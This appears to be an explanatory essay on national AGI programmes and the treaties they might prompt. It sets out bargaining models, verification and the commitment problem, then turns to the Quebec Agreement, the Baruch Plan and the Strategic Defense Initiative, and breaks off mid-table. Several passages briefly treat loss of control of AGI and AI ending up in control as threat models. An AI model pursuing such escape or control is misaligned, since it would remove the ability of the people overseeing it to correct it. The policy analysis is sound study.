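# National AGI programmes and the international agreements they may lead to

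## National AGI programmes and the two ways they lead to negotiation

A national AGI programme is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that one state directs, funds or controls, either in its own laboratories or through private companies. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. The first state to build it might gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage over every other state. It might also lose control of it. Both prospects concern people in other countries as much as the state's own citizens, which makes these programmes a diplomatic matter as well as a technical one.

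Definitions of AGI differ. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The paper adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few believe it already exists. Superintelligence, the level beyond AGI, is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly, because AI systems that do AI research would help build successors that are even better at it. Such very fast progress is called an intelligence explosion. Whether one will happen is an open question, and sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go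 through procurement and production before they change anything.

### Compute, training and weights

Training and running modern AI takes a very large amount of processing power, or compute. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in numbers of chips. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research all use the same chips, so a laboratory that uses more for one has less for the others. Compute appeals to governments because it is physical. Chips sit in large buildings that consume a great deal of electricity, and a state can count them, buy them up or refuse to export them.

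Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, on many thousands of chips at once, until it performs well. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale yet attempted. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies planning a run above 10^26 FLOP to notify the government and report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

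Model weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign state without their own government's help. Providing that help is therefore one likely way for a state to become involved in AGI development.

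### What makes an effort national

In a national programme, the state sets the goals, pays for the work, decides who gets the chips, and keeps the work secret. An effort can be national without all four of these distinguishing features, and it will often be hard to tell a favoured private company from a state project.

In the United States, some of the legal means already exist, at least on paper. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts, and lets it control how essential materials and services reach the market. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that a government could use these powers to monopolise compute while leaving the companies nominally private, which would amount to a ban on frontier training runs anywhere else. She concedes that it is disputed whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

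*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a more gradual path. The paper is a research agenda by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In its scenario, the US government first helps domestic companies with security and restricts AI exports, then becomes heavily involved in AI development itself. The government wants to keep powerful AI from adversaries and advance its own, and it would probably aim for superintelligence. The MIRI team thinks the whole strategy is reckless and describes it largely to make it less so. They also note that softer forms of state involvement raise many of the same questions, because they also aim for technological superiority.

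Secrecy is the doubtful item on the list. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that foreign governments could see them being built. In the present competition between the United States and China, Rendall and colleagues do not yet find the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But some of the work could still be hidden, because satellite images of a data centre cannot show what a training run is for or how well it went.

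### Talks that the programme's own government wants

Two routes lead from such a programme to the negotiating table. On one of them, its own government asks for the talks.

The most obvious reason for a government to negotiate with allies over its AGI programme is that it cannot finish the programme alone. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and few states have enough engineers, electricity and capital at home for a project on this scale. An ally that supplies what is missing can ask for something in return, such as access to the finished system or a say over its use. The system will also affect allies, and a government that wants their consent will find it easier to get before the system works than afterwards. Katzke and Futerman judge that the United States, working with allies, is uniquely placed to develop superintelligence. The MIRI team's list of open problems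 includes how a centralised American project would bring in AI projects abroad.

The other reason is fear of the race itself. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's planners to prepare for halting its largest training run because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In this scenario, an expert board confirms the danger, and there seems to be no safe way to proceed for some time. The United States should then tell China that it has stopped, share evidence of the dangerous capability if possible, and begin work towards a non-proliferation treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a similar change of course, in which a national project finds its own strategy too dangerous and starts to design the technology for enforcing a halt.

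How long would a government have, once it had stopped? Gan, an economist, models a leader who halts while a follower six months behind keeps going. The follower advances through its own research, at a pace *a*, and through ideas that spread from the leader, which close a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If these speeds stay constant, the follower draws level after

(1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

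As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and slows down, so the leader stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests. In Gan's worked case, a leader with a six-month lead stays ahead for about twelve months. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement. Even if they are right, a year is a short time to agree a treaty with a rival and set up a way to verify it. The rival also has to believe that the leader has stopped, and a government that has spent years promising to win will look suspicious when it announces this and asks its rival to stop too.

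### Talks that other governments force

On the other route, the pressure comes from other states. The MIRI team expects that a national project would probably alarm them, especially if it looked like a Manhattan Project for AI or called itself one. They may fear that the programme will succeed and give its owner lasting command of the world, or that it will fail and release an AI that nobody controls. Even a government with no quarrel with Washington could have the second fear.

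In analysing the fear of dominance, Katzke and Futerman grant the premise of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed state is safe today because it could retaliate after any attack. A truly decisive advantage would have to remove that ability, so a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and would have to act before it was complete. The rival might then risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using cyber operations or conventional weapons. They argue that a state can race without a significant risk of war only if its rivals do not grasp what is at stake, if it can keep the work hidden, or if its rivals think they can win. In the last case the race is close, and victory is far from assured.

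A government able to make such a threat does not have to carry it out. It can first offer to hold back its own work, then demand inspections, and keep force in reserve. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should have plans ready for a nuclear-armed adversary that uses force without trying the other steps first.

There are good reasons to doubt that rivals would go so far. Rendall and colleagues observe that superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, which policymakers are likely to dismiss as science fiction, and that an attack might fail to eliminate the programme. The two leading AI powers also both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to start a war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could make leaders willing to take a similar risk. The pressure on a leading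 programme therefore depends more on how dangerous its rivals think it is than on how dangerous it actually is. Rivals who recognise the danger late may act without making offers first.

### The leader's three options

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes three options for an AGI programme that is ahead of the others. The leader can race on to superintelligence and trust an AI system more capable than any human, sabotage the programmes behind it to gain time, or make a deal with them.

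Marsh considers racing and sabotage terrible. He thinks handing over trust probably ends with AI in control, and that sabotage gains much less time than a deal would and could plausibly lead to a world war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a healthy lead makes caution possible. The leader can use some of its lead for safety work during the intelligence explosion, and can negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is a serious argument, since a country that is level with its rival can't slow down without falling behind. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China does nothing while it loses and the American government wants a safety regime once it has won.

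A leader could also race now and negotiate later. Marsh warns that waiting has serious drawbacks, because each year adds chips that inspectors would have to find, and years of hostility worsen the information available. He would start with a modest agreement in which both sides are open about AI progress and let each other check their large data centres.

### When a deal is possible

A state will sign only an agreement it prefers to its best alternative, which is what it expects to get if the talks fail. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to its best alternative. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that, under very broad conditions, such deals exist even between states about to fight, because fighting is risky and causes losses that a settlement avoids. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous race, as the following example shows with illustrative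 numbers.

| How the race ends | Chance | Worth to the leader | Worth to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader wins | 0.6 | 100 | 0 |
| The rival wins | 0.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Disaster | 0.2 | −100 | −100 |
| Value of racing | | 40 | 0 |

Racing is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the leader and 20 − 20 = 0 to the rival. A deal that avoids the disaster leaves 100 for the two to share. The leader needs at least 40 and the rival needs more than 0, so many splits would be acceptable to both. A split of 60 to 40, for example, leaves the leader 20 better off than racing and the rival 40 better off.

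One reason states might fail to agree, in Fearon's account, is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. AI makes this worse because nobody can count capability the way they count missiles. If each side put its own chance of winning at 0.7 and the chance of disaster at zero, each would demand 70 out of 100, and no split could satisfy both.

The other reason is the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a deal when a party cannot credibly promise to keep it. Suppose the rival signs, carries on in secret, and wins outright with probability *q*. The leader gets nothing if the rival wins and keeps its 60 if the rival fails, so the deal is worth 60(1 − *q*) to the leader. Racing is worth 40, so the leader accepts the deal only if *q* is at most one third.

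At *q* = 0.2 the deal is worth 48 and the leader signs. At *q* = 0.5 it is worth 30 and the leader races, though both sides would have done better under a deal that each could trust. The parties' preferences are the same in both cases, and only the chance that cheating succeeds has changed. The purpose of verification, the methods by which the parties check on each other, is to reduce that chance.

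Giving the leader a larger share can make up for some mistrust. If the leader receives a share *x*, it needs *x*(1 − *q*) to be at least 40, so at *q* = 0.5 it would have to receive 80. If *q* is above 0.6, even the whole 100 is too little, so no deal is possible.

The promise must also hold in the other direction. A leader may offer its rival 40 per cent of the benefits of superintelligence, but once the leader has the system, it may be able to keep everything. A rival that foresees this will discount the offer and want its share of control before power shifts. Rendall and colleagues mention the hopeful possibility that AGI itself might enable countries to make binding commitments, but no state could rely on that during talks held before AGI exists.

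The range also moves when either side's best alternative changes. Marsh points out that a stronger American position makes China keener on a deal and the United States less so. In the example, if the leader's chance of winning rises to 0.75 and the rival's falls to 0.05, racing is worth 55 to the leader and −15 to the rival. The rival now has more reason to sign, but the leader will accept the 60 to 40 split only if *q* is at most one twelfth. A safer race also leaves less to bargain over. If the chance of disaster is instead halved to 0.1, and the difference is shared equally between the two sides' chances of winning, racing is worth 55 to the leader and 15 to the rival. Both sides would then accept deals that give the leader between 55 and 85, a range half as wide as before.

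### What checking has to achieve

The sum above assumes the rival will cheat, which is reasonable if it loses nothing by trying and failing. But if discovery ends the deal and restarts the race, cheating is worth 100*q* to the rival and keeping its word is worth 40, so it will comply as long as *q* is below 0.4. Checking can therefore protect a deal by removing the incentive to cheat, even if cheating could still succeed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related point that verification keeps a defector from building a large lead and so lowers the expected value of defecting.

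In Gan's model each government pays for monitoring, and a deal can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter secret cheating costs no more than either side gains from the deal. With his illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating is then no better than complying if the chance of detecting it in time is about 32 per cent. How soon it must be detected depends on how long the cheat needs to catch up. If catching up takes twelve months, the necessary monitoring is affordable. If it takes less than about seven, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, and the deal collapses even though neither side's intentions have worsened. Gan admits that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. Even at the 32 per cent threshold, about two in three attempts to cheat would succeed, which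 a cautious government might find intolerable.

Katzke and Futerman think this approach is too pessimistic. Gan's game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating while the other complies. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma. If building it alone brings a serious risk of war, loss of control or a coup at home, a state has no reason to cheat unless it expects its rival to race. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. Verification would then be needed mainly to establish trust in the early years, and could do so even if it were far from perfect.

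The disagreement is about how much leaders believe a secret victory would be worth. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed, but real governments may discount the danger they describe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a reason they might: the benefits of more capable AI go mainly to whoever develops it, while everyone shares the catastrophic risks. A negotiator who does not know which game the other side thinks it is playing would be wise to prepare for the prisoner's dilemma.

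Gan's model leaves out the risk that an inspector who learns enough to confirm compliance may also learn military secrets. States have often preferred an arms race to taking that risk. Katzke and Futerman believe this problem would defeat any attempt to control AI in general, since civilian and military uses look alike. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence projects, which should be distinguishable from ordinary AI work as long as they need the largest data centres. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make them harder to distinguish. Still, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that geopolitical rivals cooperated substantially during the Cold War.

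### Three kinds of arrangement

Current proposals differ mainly in who shares the work. In an allied project, several allied governments own and oversee one AGI effort. This suits a leading country that needs chips, money or consent from its allies, and the partners already have some trust in one another. However, rivals are left out and may find a coalition more alarming than a single state.

A joint laboratory is a single AI research and development facility that several states, possibly including rivals, run together. Each member can watch the work from inside and shares control from the start, which partly solves the commitment problem. But each must also accept that the others will learn what it knows, and that one of them might copy the weights and leave.

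Under agreed limits, each state keeps its own programme instead of joining a common laboratory, and accepts restrictions that range from a cap on the size of training runs to a complete halt to frontier development. The states don't have to share ownership of anything, but each keeps the chips and staff it would need to break the agreement, so the value of *q* depends almost entirely on inspection.

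## The atomic bomb project: a deal with Britain and a failed plan with the Soviet Union

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, led the United States into two negotiations. The United States reached an agreement with Britain, its ally, in 1943, on worse terms than Britain could probably have had two years earlier. Congress ended most of Britain's benefits under the agreement in 1946. That same year, the United States offered the Soviet Union, its rival, a plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union turned down.

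### Britain waits too long

In the summer of 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in work on an atomic bomb. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, had calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, where earlier estimates had been in tons. In July 1941 a British government committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. The American project was moving so slowly that the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States in August to find out why, and he learned that the official in charge had locked the British reports in a safe.

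In October 1941, after the right people had read the reports, President Roosevelt wrote to Churchill to suggest that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, and his assurance of goodwill led to nothing definite. His advisers accepted that the full-scale plants would have to be built in North America, but they doubted American security and worried that the United States might withdraw from the world after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. Britain's own security was worse. A Soviet agent, John Cairncross, gave Moscow a copy of the British committee's report. The two countries continued to exchange information but kept their programmes separate.

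The offer did not last. After Pearl Harbor the American project had almost unlimited money, and by June 1942 the US Army was paying for most of an $85 million programme. In July Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger. Britain now asked for the partnership it had earlier shown little enthusiasm for. In January 1943 the Americans replied that they would share only information that Britain could use in the present war. Britain was not building a production plant, so it would receive very little. It could have started one, but the plant would have taken labour and steel from the war effort and would probably have been finished too late to affect the war.

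### The Quebec Agreement

Churchill took the matter to Roosevelt, and on 19 August 1943 the two leaders signed a secret agreement in Quebec. The International Churchill Society (2023) reprints the text, which has five articles:

1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent.
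4. Britain would have only those post-war industrial and commercial advantages that the American president considered fair.
5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

Britain accepted the fourth article in exchange for the others. American officials suspected that Britain wanted the information for its post-war industry, and Churchill gave up the claim to reassure them. The preamble, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, justifies this on the grounds that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources, so the United States had borne a far greater expense.

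Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian sat on the committee. Canada had not signed the agreement, but it had uranium and was contributing to the work. In a letter now in the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill told the Canadian prime minister on the day of signing that Roosevelt had agreed to Canada's seat. American and British scientists working on the same research problem could exchange all their information. The two governments would share information about the design and operation of the large plants case by case, and only where this would help finish the project sooner. Britain therefore had the freest access where its people were useful. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the distinction between research and plants to keep almost all British scientists away from the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

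On paper, Britain also had a veto over the use of the American bomb. In July 1945 its representatives consented to the attack on Japan, and Churchill later recalled that whether to use the bomb was never an issue.

### How the agreement came apart

Churchill saw that the Quebec terms might not outlast the war. In September 1944, he and Roosevelt initialled another document at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park. According to the US State Department's summary, the two countries were to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat unless both agreed to end it.

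Roosevelt died seven months later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies these years for lessons about AI, describes how secrecy had kept an important wartime agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill from most American policymakers, including President Truman, who ignored it when he found out. Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised either when it passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, created a category of "restricted data" and ended technical cooperation with every other country, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. McMahon told Churchill years later that he would have acted differently if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

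Britain still had a claim on uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which it had been buying jointly with the United States. In January 1948 it traded much of that ore, and its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, for a limited exchange of information. Britain had decided a year earlier to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The two countries did not resume real cooperation on weapons until 1958, by which time the first Soviet satellite had also alarmed the Americans.

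Britain's bargaining power depended on what the United States would lose without its help. In 1941 the United States would have lost a head start of many months, and by 1943 the help of some excellent physicists. By 1946 Congress knew of nothing it would lose. Britain regained some bargaining power once it could build nuclear weapons alone. An ally of a national AGI programme would lose bargaining power in the same way if the country running the programme learned to do without the ally's chips, engineers or money, so the ally would do well to settle terms early and have them written into law. Britain might not have kept its advantage even if it had done this. Roosevelt's letter of 1941 was an invitation to talk, and an equal partnership might not have survived the difference in spending that followed.

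### Warnings before Hiroshima

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the first attempt to involve the Soviet Union, meeting Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. He wanted the Western allies to tell Moscow about the project and open talks on "international control", the usual term for regulating atomic weapons and the technology behind them through a treaty or an international body. He argued for telling Moscow before the bomb was finished, when the news could still be taken as a gesture of trust rather than a threat. But he had no specific proposals for inspections, raw materials or the order in which steps towards control would be taken.

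Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, it mainly raised concern that he might be a security risk. In the Hyde Park paper, which promised Britain post-war collaboration, Roosevelt and Churchill also rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Stalin already had spies reporting on the project, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist Britain had sent to work on it. Roosevelt and Churchill could still have made the gesture Bohr wanted, and it would have told Stalin little he did not already know.

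Others inside the programme reached similar conclusions. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long. The Franck Report warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement would depend on, and recommended first demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. But a panel of senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

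After Hiroshima the idea gained powerful supporters. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had wanted to trade atomic information for a more liberal Soviet regime. By September 1945 he had dropped this condition and proposed a simple agreement in which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. He presented the plan just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest watching for officials who are about to leave office, since they can back an idealistic policy at little risk to themselves. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, began to support the idea when he noticed that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In December 1945 he persuaded Stalin to accept a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

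### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United States now needed a proposal, so in January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, partly to keep atomic policy out of the hands of Congress. The committee gave the work to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist. The consultants first met in late January and wrote the most detailed American plan of the period in less than eight weeks. Their report reached the State Department on 16 March and the public on 28 March, according to *The failed plan to centralize the nukes*.

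The consultants decided that inspection alone would not be enough. If states ran their own uranium plants and promised to make only fuel, inspectors would have to judge the operators' intentions, because the same plants could also make material for bombs, and governments would have good reason to mislead them. If no state were allowed to run such a plant, inspectors would only have to find one to show a violation. The consultants also doubted that inspectors could keep up, because people who did no atomic research themselves would not know enough to recognise new threats, as an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory explains.

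They therefore divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. The dangerous activities were mining and refining uranium and thorium, producing uranium-235 and plutonium in quantity, and researching explosives. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the materials and do this work itself. It would license states and companies to carry out the safe activities, such as working with medical isotopes and running small research reactors and some power stations.

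The authority would have had no army. It would have relied instead on spreading its plants across many countries to create what the consultants called a "strategic balance among nations". If a government had seized the plants on its territory, it would have alerted other countries, which would have had plants on their own territory to turn to. Some designs for a shared AI laboratory borrow from this authority.

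Much of the plan's safe category depended on "denaturing" reactor fuel. The consultants hoped that adding another form of the same element would make the fuel unusable in bombs while still allowing it to produce power. They admitted that a state with enough skill could reverse the process. Other scientists and Groves attacked the idea within weeks, and it has never worked as the consultants hoped. The report also left open whether the United Nations would destroy or keep existing bombs, and when the United States would stop making more.

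### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work, and he rewrote the plan with the help of friends who knew little about atomic matters. On 14 June 1946 he opened his speech to the UN commission with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Williams (2005) calls the speech revolutionary. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that had little in common with Baruch's.

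| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | An international authority, from the mines onwards | The authority, but private firms mine and refine | States, which promise not to make or use bombs |
| What comes first | A handover of information and plants in stages | A survey of resources, including Soviet ones | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At the end, with no date | At the end, once controls work | Within three months |
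| What happens to violators | Other states have warning and plants of their own | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each state's own courts punish them, and the veto stays |

Baruch fought hardest over the veto. Acheson, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought he was wasting his effort, because they believed that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could choose whether to go to war, and a UN voting rule would make little difference. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to give way.

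At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and this killed the plan because it was pointless without Soviet participation. A physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation had predicted that any international authority would in practice be American, and the vote of ten to nothing was consistent with this Soviet complaint.

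### Why the plan failed

Each government proposed an order of steps in which the other took the first large risk. Wallace compared the American version to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have taken the information and withdrawn. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs while a much larger Soviet army stood in Europe, and without any assurance that Soviet scientists had stopped work.

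This is another example of the commitment problem, and smaller steps might have eased it. But it is hard to blame the timetable alone for the plan's failure, because diplomats could have bargained over it and in 1946 they hardly tried. Baruch's team believed that their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to a weaker one.

Inspection was harder to resolve. The United States could not disarm without knowing what was happening inside the Soviet Union, but Stalin would not admit foreign inspectors, who could observe his regime and identify targets for an attack on his atomic plants. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have told the Americans enough without seeming to Soviet leaders to threaten their state's existence. Their view is supported by how the two countries verified the first limits on their strategic arsenals,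 agreed in 1972. They relied mainly on satellites and other means that needed no inspectors on the ground.

Many historians think Stalin would have refused in any case. He fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, did not seem to fear an arms race, and thought he could catch up. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." Soviet determination was therefore partly a response to what Moscow believed about American intentions.

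Truman seems to have been attracted to international control in early 1946, and nothing suggests that the consultants were cynical. But by the middle of the year the administration had given up hope and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would take the blame. The historian Shane Maddock thinks Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. They expect rivals to react the same way to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

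American leaders also badly overestimated how long they could manage without a deal. From late 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people could question his reasoning. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by Carl Shulman that Soviet national income in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, which makes it odd that anyone thought the country too poor to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, far closer to Bush and Conant's estimate of four years. A government that believed their estimate would have had more reason to compromise.

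Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced too many obstacles for better policymaking to have saved it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a more accommodating Soviet leader or two countries of equal strength. Equality did eventually help, since both countries had very large arsenals by 1972. That year the House Foreign Affairs Committee reexamined the failure in *The Baruch Plan*, hoping to inform the next round of arms talks. Zaidi and Dafoe's conclusion about 1946 still rests on a single case, and on much better evidence from the American side than from the Soviet side.

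The United States did not use force to stop the Soviet programme either. Several generals wanted to, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. But the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where the most important targets were. A strike would probably have led to a Soviet invasion of western Europe, and the American public was tired of war. Overconfidence also had one good effect, because officials who expected a long monopoly saw no need to hurry.

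### Is the bomb a good guide to AI?

Politicians and AI companies often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and in 2026 several specialists objected. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who is in command, how safety works, and the Manhattan Project label itself. She partly accepts the comparison on command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a powerful model almost alone, so the comparison is a useful warning about leaving so much to one person. However, the history of nuclear weapons has no equivalent of a public release. A launch kills people within the hour, while a released model does its harm later, through many users with their own purposes.

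Ownership is another difference. The American government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. The consultants of 1946 could propose handing plants to an international authority because governments already had them. A government that wanted to do the same with AI would first need control over its AI companies. This lends some support to the argument in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that states should learn to govern AI at home before they attempt international frameworks.

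An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika summarised in Russian, adds that inspectors can track nuclear material much more easily than the ingredients of AI. AI has also had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The essay also warns against overrating the nuclear record, since some of its supposed successes are still disputed. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, suspects that historical analogies in general offer comfort, because people who invoke the nuclear arms race know that the world survived it. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes arms control ended well, but the Baruch Plan offers little such comfort because it failed.

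Zaidi and Dafoe themselves raise what may be the most serious difference for a treaty. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. Nobody has found a similar plateau in the value of AI. If there is none, each side will always have something to gain by cheating on a limit, however much both already have. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also listed differences that make agreement easier now. For example, the great powers know more about each other, and their economic systems are less opposed than they were in 1946.

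Some parts of the plan do not carry over well to AI. The consultants wanted to own every uranium mine because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but hospitals and banks also use them, which makes dangerous work harder to separate from safe work. A technical safeguard that leaves a model useful but harmless might separate the two, but like denaturing, it may turn out to be removable.

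The lessons that hold up despite the critics' objections are about how governments deal with one another. As the leading country needs its ally less, it offers the ally worse terms, whatever technology they are building. A promise that the legislature has never seen is easy to break, and officials who guard secrets can mislead their own government about the size of its lead. The dispute over which side must act first would recur with any AI treaty that asked one side to reveal its data centres before the other accepted limits.

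Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* accepts most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons but still defends the comparison, citing a worry among physicists on the bomb project in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and tested a bomb in 1945. Governments negotiating over AGI have no such calculation, so they may disagree about the danger before they discuss who should disarm first.

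## Rivals who fear a programme: the Strategic Defense Initiative and the threat to sabotage AGI projects

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would try to build a defence against nuclear missiles. According to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him. The programme became known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", because many of its designs relied on lasers and other weapons in space. It never produced a working shield, but the Soviet Union made it a central issue at two summits. SDI is therefore a useful test of the second route to negotiation, in which rivals press for talks because they fear what a programme will produce.

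### Why a shield looked like a threat

Each superpower relied on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. An American shield would probably have failed against a full Soviet attack, but if the United States struck first and destroyed most Soviet missiles on the ground, the shield might have stopped the rest. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, points out that American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two countries had agreed to stay almost undefended, so that neither could hope to strike first and survive.

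SDI looked more threatening to Soviet leaders because the United States was also modernising its long-range forces and was about to put missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice. They saw the three together as a coordinated attempt to overturn the military balance.

Soviet scientists were calmer. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Even so, fear of SDI led to a matching Soviet programme before it led to any agreement. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes, one for defences on the ground and the other mainly for weapons in space, to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed its own shield. The defence industry had pushed for them because they brought money, and according to Podvig, the leaders who doubted that the programmes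 were wise had no alternative to offer.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power that March, met Reagan in Geneva in November. Both wanted fewer offensive weapons. Reagan offered to share the shield once it worked, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum. He also feared that SDI would let the United States strike first.

### Reykjavik, October 1986

Gorbachev asked for another meeting in September 1986, and the two leaders met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. The Americans expected little. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) includes a White House memo predicting that Gorbachev would be coy. It was written on the same day that he told his staff to prepare proposals that could achieve a breakthrough.

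On the first day Gorbachev proposed halving every type of strategic weapon, including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried the Americans. Both countries would also remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and he no longer insisted on counting British and French weapons. In return he wanted both sides to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Reagan proposed eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles and offered a treaty that would commit the United States to sharing the benefits of its defences.

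The American record in the US State Department's *Cold War* (1986) shows that by the last session the two sides' texts overlapped a good deal.

| | Soviet text | American text |
|---|---|---|
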